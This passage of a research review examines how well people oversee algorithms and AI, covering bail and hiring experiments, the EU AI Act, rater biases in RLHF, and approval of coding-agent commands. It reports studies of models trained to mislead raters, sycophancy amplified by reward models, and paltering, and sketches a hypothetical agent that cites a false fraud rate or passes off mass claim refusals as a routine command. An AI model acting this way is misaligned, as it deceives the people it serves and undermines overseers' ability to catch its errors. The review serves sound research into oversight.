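The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals were equally likely to follow either, and that their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the experiment, warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

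This result is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer to make a biased system fair. It also bears on the hypothesis that reviewers are too strict on moral content. If professionals were generally suspicious of machines on moral matters, they should have followed both AIs less when the decision raised questions of fairness. But they would also have had to notice the unfairness, which a single recommendation rarely reveals, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted an openly sexist argument.

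Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits their existing beliefs, such as stereotypes about a group, and ignoring it when it doesn't. In a Dutch experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Without that comparison, the results could be mistaken for automation bias, which is undue deference to a machine.

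The researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold for officials in general.

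Court records contain patterns that look like selective adherence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Judges see things that the records leave out, and these could explain some of the differences without bias, but only if they consistently favoured white defendants.

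In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. After it was introduced, screeners investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. The Dane County trial also found no substantial effect on racial differences, but its early results suggested that the PSA made judges more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with men it rated as risky.

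Bonnefon and colleagues describe experiments in which people were less outraged when a machine discriminated than when a human did, perhaps because they don't think a machine means to discriminate. If reviewers react the same way, they will tolerate discrimination, one of the most serious moral faults, more readily from a machine than from a colleague.

### Do reviewers override on moral or factual grounds?

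None of these studies directly separates moral from factual reasons for overriding a recommendation. Researchers see which recommendations a reviewer rejected and infer the reason from who benefited.

Virginia provides the clearest example of judges overriding a tool for what were probably moral reasons. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges often spared them prison or jail anyway. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

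They attribute this leniency to a long tradition of treating young people as less culpable. If they are right, the judges could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved a shorter sentence. The shorter sentence would count as a mistake in a study that measured only reoffending. But the judges' reasons are inferred here too. Some may have underestimated how often young people reoffend, or expected prison to do a teenager more harm.

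Moral grounds for decisions are less of a problem for Angelova and colleagues' conclusions about bail, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, even where the law doesn't allow it. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed defendants of different ages separately, which is some evidence that sympathy for the young doesn't explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm.

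A policy change in Kentucky comes close to separating facts from values in the machine's output. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the change added a value judgement about what to do at a given level of risk.

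Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares these cases with high-risk ones, for which judges received no such recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Not all of this increase came from the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

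This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professionals resist value judgements from machines. The judges already had the factual prediction, and many changed their decisions when they were also given the value judgement. However, they may not have seen it as the machine's own. People had decided which scores should lead to release, so a judge could reasonably have treated the recommendation as state policy. The result shows that professionals can be quick to adopt a value judgement that has official backing, which a chatbot's opinion about what a defendant deserves would not have.

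### How does blame affect a review?

Albright explains the Kentucky result by arguing that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, and part of the blame falls on whoever designed it. To test this, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, so the prediction should have told them nothing new. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. This fits the blame explanation well, but it also fits the simpler one that judges did what the state recommended.

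Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced risk scores for them, even though the scores were meant to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, with no matching reduction for low-risk ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack adverts in the 1988 US presidential campaign.

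The same fear can make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. How strictly people judge a machine's recommendation may therefore depend less on whether it is moral or factual than on which decision would be easier to defend in public.

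Agreeing with a machine might not protect reviewers from blame as well as judges hope. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash when each acts alone. When a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. Nearly all of this evidence is about driving, and a driver who fails to brake is not much like a judge who follows an official recommendation. But if the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who approves a machine's mistake will get most of the blame. Myers and Everett similarly found that participants blamed people more for following moral advice from an AI than from a human.

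Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real cases of harm by AI, such as software that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. The options didn't include a person who had reviewed the AI's output, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold the company less responsible if there were a reviewer, or hold a reviewer less responsible because an AI was involved.

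Organisations already try to shift blame this way. Joo recalls that in 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating patients on the front line. Its leaders apologised and blamed a very complex algorithm.

Malpractice law also puts pressure on doctors who review AI recommendations, because it generally compares a doctor's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done. While an AI tool is new, a doctor who departs from standard treatment on its advice takes a legal risk, and one who ignores it and gives standard treatment is fairly safe. Once most colleagues use the tool, ignoring a correct warning becomes the riskier choice. Doctors could therefore go from relying on AI too little to relying on it too much, even if their view of its accuracy stayed the same. This is an argument from incentives,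 and showing how strongly doctors respond to them would take evidence from real or simulated trials.

### What does the law expect of overseers?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

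The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the two kinds of decision in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Article 14 mainly requires that oversight be possible. The professionals in that experiment could reject any recommendation, yet the discrimination continued. Knowing about automation bias might not have helped them either, because they couldn't tell a fair AI from an unfair one.

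Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, made a general version of this objection in 2022. He argues that rules on human oversight assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and override it when they should, but that the evidence shows they mostly can't. In his view, the rules do harm because they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm. *Better together*, an article on fairness and oversight under the AI Act, cites Green as a sceptic about whether the law can secure meaningful oversight at all.

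The bail judges who did no better than chance support Green's doubts about reviewers' abilities, as does the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The best reply is that some reviewers have those abilities. Allegheny's screeners corrected many scores that were too low, about a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and Dane County's judges made fewer mistakes than they would have by following every recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky, because it would have put every faulty score into effect.

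Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. According to *Better together*, legal scholars often see it as a way to preserve human autonomy. This is a good reason to keep a human in charge of criminal sentencing or a child-welfare investigation. But it doesn't answer Green's complaint about false reassurance, because a government that presents human review as a safeguard against errors is claiming that the reviewer will catch them.

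Green's proposal holds up against both replies because it allows that some human oversight may work, and requires an agency to find out whether its own reviewers can do the job. Allegheny County could have offered its screeners' record as evidence. An employer using the discriminatory AI from the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have had no similar evidence, even if its staff had full authority to reject every recommendation.

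## Could these biases distort the human feedback used to train and test AI?

These biases probably could distort human feedback, but the evidence is much stronger for judgements about facts than for judgements about values. Raters overlook factual errors in confident text, and the models that developers train to predict raters' choices also favour confident answers. The claims that raters hold AI to special moral rules when they rate its answers, and that arguing about values makes them miss factual errors, are only inferences.

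### How do human ratings enter training?

Developers use human ratings in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices.
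3. The developer trains the AI to give answers that score highly.

A rater's bias enters at step 1. The reward model can't tell it apart from good judgement, because its only task is to predict what raters choose. Most reward models assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

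Step 3 can then amplify the bias. Suppose an AI gives a confident wrong answer to a question 30% of the time and a cautious correct one 70% of the time. Raters who compare the two pick the wrong answer 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training, which in this simple case changes the odds of the wrong answer as follows:

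$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta (r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes the AI towards high scores. If $\beta$ is 5, training raises the AI's rate of wrong answers from 30% to 76%. If raters had picked the wrong answer only 40% of the time, the same training would have lowered the rate from 30% to about 5%. Training amplifies raters' preferences, so it reduces errors that they usually catch.

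Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers measured reward models, so the bias in raters is an inference. Raters might find agreement kinder, or they might share the user's mistake.

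Raters usually know that a machine wrote every answer. The small penalty that Meincke and colleagues found for advice labelled as an AI's therefore can't favour one candidate over another. If a rater marks both answers down by the same amount, that amount disappears when the reward model subtracts one score from the other. (People's preference for model-written moral reasoning in blind comparisons is no guide either, since a model wrote both answers.)

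General distrust of machines matters when people test a finished model by scoring its answers one at a time against a pass mark, because harsh raters could fail a model whose moral advice is sound. When raters compare two answers instead, holding machines to a special standard matters only if it affects them differently. For example, a rater who thinks machines shouldn't make moral judgements may prefer whichever answer declines to make one.

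### Do raters reward confident mistakes?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of online workers score the overall quality of AI outputs and another group mark specific errors in them. Factual errors lowered the overall scores, but much less than refusing to answer did. Without telling the workers, the researchers then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Workers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

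This is good evidence that tone affects how people judge facts. However, the researchers measured raters' accuracy against their own checks, and they knew what they were testing. The models are also old, and a rater today would probably face fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked at what happens after training. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also missed many more of the errors:

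| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

However, the training had serious problems. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that the AI lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages. The AI could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

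When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. But those judges had help that the reward model lacked, such as quotations from the text.

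The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about normal training. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the facts, because real people approved the wrong answers. A rater who never checks facts would give the reward model a similar signal, so this failure could still occur in training without bugs. How often this happens is unknown.

Later work suggests that the preference for confidence persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average. Some newer models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, penalised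 length instead. Developers can evidently change what a reward model favours, but they sometimes overcorrect.

Citations can have the same effect as confidence. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared answers from AI systems that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported its claims (0.27 against 0.29 in the study's statistical model). But users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. These users may know or care more about sources, so human raters probably vary in how lax they are about facts.

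*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a result closer to Wen and colleagues' original claim. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about marketplaces, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

Bad ratings may also be hard for developers to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, when it was shown instead.

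This result suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, and the original choices may have been sensible. In a separate test, Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably overlook.

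Adding more raters helps if their mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often share the same working conditions, which could push their errors in the same direction. The paper proposes a way to audit for this but doesn't measure how common it is. If developers also test the finished model with similar raters, the test will tend to reward the same errors as the training did.

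These studies support the claim that raters are too lax about factual errors stated confidently, but not that they are laxer about facts than about morals, because none of the studies compared the same raters on both.

### Do raters reward the rules they want machines to follow?

When resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to choose fairness over maximum welfare. A rater might therefore let a doctor give a kidney to the patient with the most to gain, but prefer an AI's answer that recommends a lottery. A reward model trained on such ratings would then score answers that recommend lotteries more highly.

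If the AI itself will allocate kidneys, this isn't obviously a distortion, because the raters have said how they want it to behave. It is a distortion if the AI drafts advice for a doctor to sign, because the doctor gets advice based on rules that people meant for machines. The ratings would also mislead a developer who took them as evidence of what people think is right in general.

The claim that raters do this is an inference, because participants in the research on value forks judged characters in stories rather than choosing between answers for training. A direct test would give all raters the same pairs of answers, tell half the raters that the answers came from human officials, and compare the two groups' choices.

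Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two sets of ratings and found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Many raters may have no settled view on questions of value, in which case they can't be applying a firm standard to machines or people.

However, consistency checks wouldn't reveal a special standard for machines. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else. Likewise, a rater who always takes "acceptable" to mean "acceptable for a machine" would pass every consistency check.

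Raters who object to machines making moral judgements might also reward refusals. Refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study, which is a little evidence against this. But the tasks there were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and people may be more likely to accept a refusal as the right answer to a moral question than to a request for a recipe.

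### Can a moral disagreement hide a false fact?

Imagine that a benefits office asks an AI whether to pay a housing claim from a woman who has moved twice in the past year. The AI recommends refusal on the grounds that 30% of claims like hers are fraudulent (the true figure is 3%) and that paying them is unfair to honest taxpayers.

A reviewer who is strict on values and lax on facts will object to the argument about fairness. They might say that the office shouldn't punish this woman for what other claimants have done, and ask for a recommendation that treats her as an individual. The AI then suggests holding back payment until an investigator has interviewed her, "given the 30% fraud rate", and the reviewer approves. The AI has dropped the unfair refusal but now uses the false figure to justify a delay.

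The false figure also affects whether the delay is fair. Among 1,000 such claims, a 30% fraud rate would mean delaying 700 honest claimants to investigate 300 fraudulent ones, or about two honest people for each fraud. At the true rate of 3%, the office would delay 970 honest people to investigate 30 frauds, or about 32 for each. Someone could reasonably accept the first ratio and reject the second. If the reviewer had checked the figure at the start, there might have been little to argue about, because even someone who worries mainly about taxpayers might pay a claim with a 3% risk of fraud.

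The same thing could happen in training. If a rater prefers the delay to the refusal, the reward model learns something about fairness but nothing about the fraud rate, because both answers contain the same false figure. To learn about the rate, it would need a comparison with an answer that gives the correct figure. If that answer is cautious ("the rate seems to be about 3%, but the records are incomplete"), a careless rater may still prefer the one that confidently states 30%.

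It is not known how often real raters behave like this, and the evidence that value disputes distract them from facts is only indirect. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They focused on working out what the agent was doing, which made them more likely to overlook the manipulation. So one demanding task can distract a supervisor from another, but neither task involved a moral disagreement.

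One finding suggests the opposite. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some texts that answered a completely different request. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a text false. One obvious fault seems to have made them think worse of everything else. A reviewer who dislikes the AI's view of fairness might therefore distrust its fraud figure too. It's unclear whether they would then look the figure up or just give the whole answer a low score.

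Researchers could test this by putting the same false figure in two versions of a recommendation, one with a provocative argument about fairness and the other with a bland one, and counting how many reviewers correct the figure in each version.

### What happens when people approve an agent's actions?

AI agents act on a user's behalf, for instance by running commands on a computer, and many ask for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate isn't necessarily too high.

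Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

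Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with the automated check, which gives it an interest in the outcome. Even so, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a miss rate as high as 86%.

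Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected about 3% of them, as real users do with requests in general, their $d'$ would be about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.9. That would make them lax and poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the most likely reason is that many testers didn't read them.

People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by being suspicious of everything, and only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Threats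 are much rarer in real use, so ordinary users will probably miss a larger share of them.

People also notice errors more easily when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily spotted mistakes that caused an automatic check to fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the mistake and remained highly confident. Some had made only generic checks, while others saw evidence of the fault and misread it.

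*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers similarly treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This is risky if training teaches models to pass the tests that people usually write. Before training, wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test the evaluator wrote. The cut-off prompts that Chandna and colleagues found in the programming task may also have contributed to this.

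In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they pay more attention when work is important or risky, though one interviewee admitted to often approving requests without much thought when in a rush.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. This difference is weak evidence of how people review moral content, because few plans or requests are likely to involve moral questions. It could partly reflect users being stricter about values than about facts, since a plan involves choices about what the user wants, while a command is a technical step. But users may also reject a plan just to improve it, and plans may be wrong more often than commands.

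An agent can also present a moral decision as a technical one. Suppose the benefits office's AI, instead of writing a recommendation, asks permission to run a script that changes the status of 1,000 claims to "refused". A reviewer who would have questioned the fairness of a written recommendation may approve the script as a routine command. If the developer uses such approvals as training data, the agent will learn that refusing those claims was acceptable, though nobody considered whether it was fair. This is a conjecture, but the low rate at which reviewers catch clearly dangerous commands makes it plausible.

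## What makes reviewers better calibrated?

Most remedies researchers have tested make reviewers stricter or more lenient, but few help them tell faulty outputs from sound ones, which is often the bigger problem. The most promising approach is to collect a person's judgement and the AI's separately, and bring in a second person when the two judgements differ. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions with known answers, so applying it to moral content is largely an inference.

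### Does reducing aversion help?

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions reduced aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the situation in which people use the algorithm worked best (0.55). The researchers suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective.

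Both measures make reviewers more likely to accept an output, whether or not it is right. That would help a reviewer who is too strict on moral content but harm one who is too lax on facts. Describing a value judgement as objective could also hide the fact that it is a value judgement. *Preventing algorithm aversion* has the same limit. Across five studies with 1,167 participants, people used algorithms more when a label described them as learning, which doesn't mean they used them well.

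Some aversion to AI may be useful for checking facts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that organisations shouldn't try to talk fact-checkers out of their doubts. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures, so rejecting an output should take as little extra work as possible.

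A better measure of success is whether a person and an AI together beat whichever of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did much better than people alone (0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

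In one experiment, the AI classified 73% of bird photographs correctly, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, organisations should choose reviewers who could do the work themselves. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and as AI improves, there will be more tasks where adding a person lowers accuracy.

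Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the researchers recommend giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

### Feedback and track records

Feedback can improve both a reviewer's threshold and their knowledge of where a system fails. For instance, it made Jones and colleagues' participants much less willing to follow a bad chatbot. But feedback is scarce in real work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that if anybody knew the true answer, there would be no need for a human screener.

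Feedback can also make matters worse when faults are rare. In that study, it shifted people's thresholds, but they still tended to miss rare fakes. If 99 of every 100 outputs are sound, a reviewer who accepts everything will be told 99 times that they were right.

When a moral question has no agreed answer, an organisation could tell reviewers what a panel decided or whether someone later won an appeal. This would teach reviewers to agree with the panel or the appeal court, which is an improvement only if those bodies judge well.

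Track records mainly help with the threshold, because they show how common faults are but not which outputs contain them. They can change people's minds. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine after seeing that its success rate was better than the doctor's. Officials often lack this information. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since many of the tool's other ratings may be sound, but an official who knew the 18% figure would have good reason to check high-risk ratings more carefully.

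That example also shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. For a chatbot that mixes facts and values, reviewers would need separate records for different kinds of factual claim and, for moral recommendations, a record of how often a panel agreed. A general warning gives them much less information. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but they could have noticed some errors and still missed most of them.

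### Hiding the source

If a label changes how strictly people judge the same content, removing the label should remove the difference. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of labels on more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as given by either an AI or another teacher, and could revise the score. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, when the score was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after the teachers' review was 22% larger if the score was labelled as AI-generated. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference.

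This evidence is valuable because the participants were professionals judging something close to their daily work. The effect is also the opposite of the small penalty Meincke and colleagues found for moral advice labelled as an AI's. Hiding the source would therefore make teachers more critical of an AI's harsh marks and readers less critical of its moral advice. A mark is partly a judgement about what a student deserves, so the teachers' deference is some evidence against the idea that professionals are always strict with machines on questions of fairness.

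Hiding the source of an output doesn't help reviewers spot faults, and it removes useful information if the AI makes more mistakes than a colleague would. It is also hard to do, because someone whose job is to oversee an AI knows where the outputs come from unless the organisation mixes in work by humans.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was probably guilty. An AI's assessment contradicted the statements in one of three cases. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment, and the other half gave it afterwards. A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the assessment was wrong in three of them. The table shows how many people answered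 correctly when the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, Experiment 1 | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment on screen, Experiment 1 | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| All three decisions with the AI's assessment on screen, Experiment 2 | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Judging first led to much better initial judgements, but many people then abandoned them. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Few people adopted the AI's wrong assessment outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 chose "medium probability", a compromise between the AI's assessment and the evidence.

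Other ways of making people think before they accept an answer have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the most effective were often the most frustrating to use. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a ten-second pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy when people's trust was high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce bias from an AI's advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

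The organisation can instead stop people from revising their first judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure that works like this:

1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements:

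| When the person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Right answers when the person sees the AI's advice | Right answers when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer of their own to defend, so they were much more likely to side with the AI when it was right, but also more likely to do so when it was wrong. At these rates, the second person does better overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements, and here it was right in about 62%.

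This procedure requires only that people be reasonably good at the task, not that they can tell good advice from bad. Its main drawback is that it needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation can use its best reviewer as the second person, since that person sees only the disputed cases. But if the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks it. The procedure's advantage could also disappear where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. All ten datasets had correct answers, so on moral questions the procedure might only produce agreement.

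### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of 250 displays contained a T. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and showed them where it was after they answered. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. These students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no detectable increase in false alarms, so they seem to have become better at telling Ts from the other shapes.

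However, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. An office that plants only wrong dates may therefore train its reviewers to find mainly wrong dates. Planted moral violations would probably need to be varied for the same reason, though the result may not carry over at all, because searching for a letter is very different from reading an argument.

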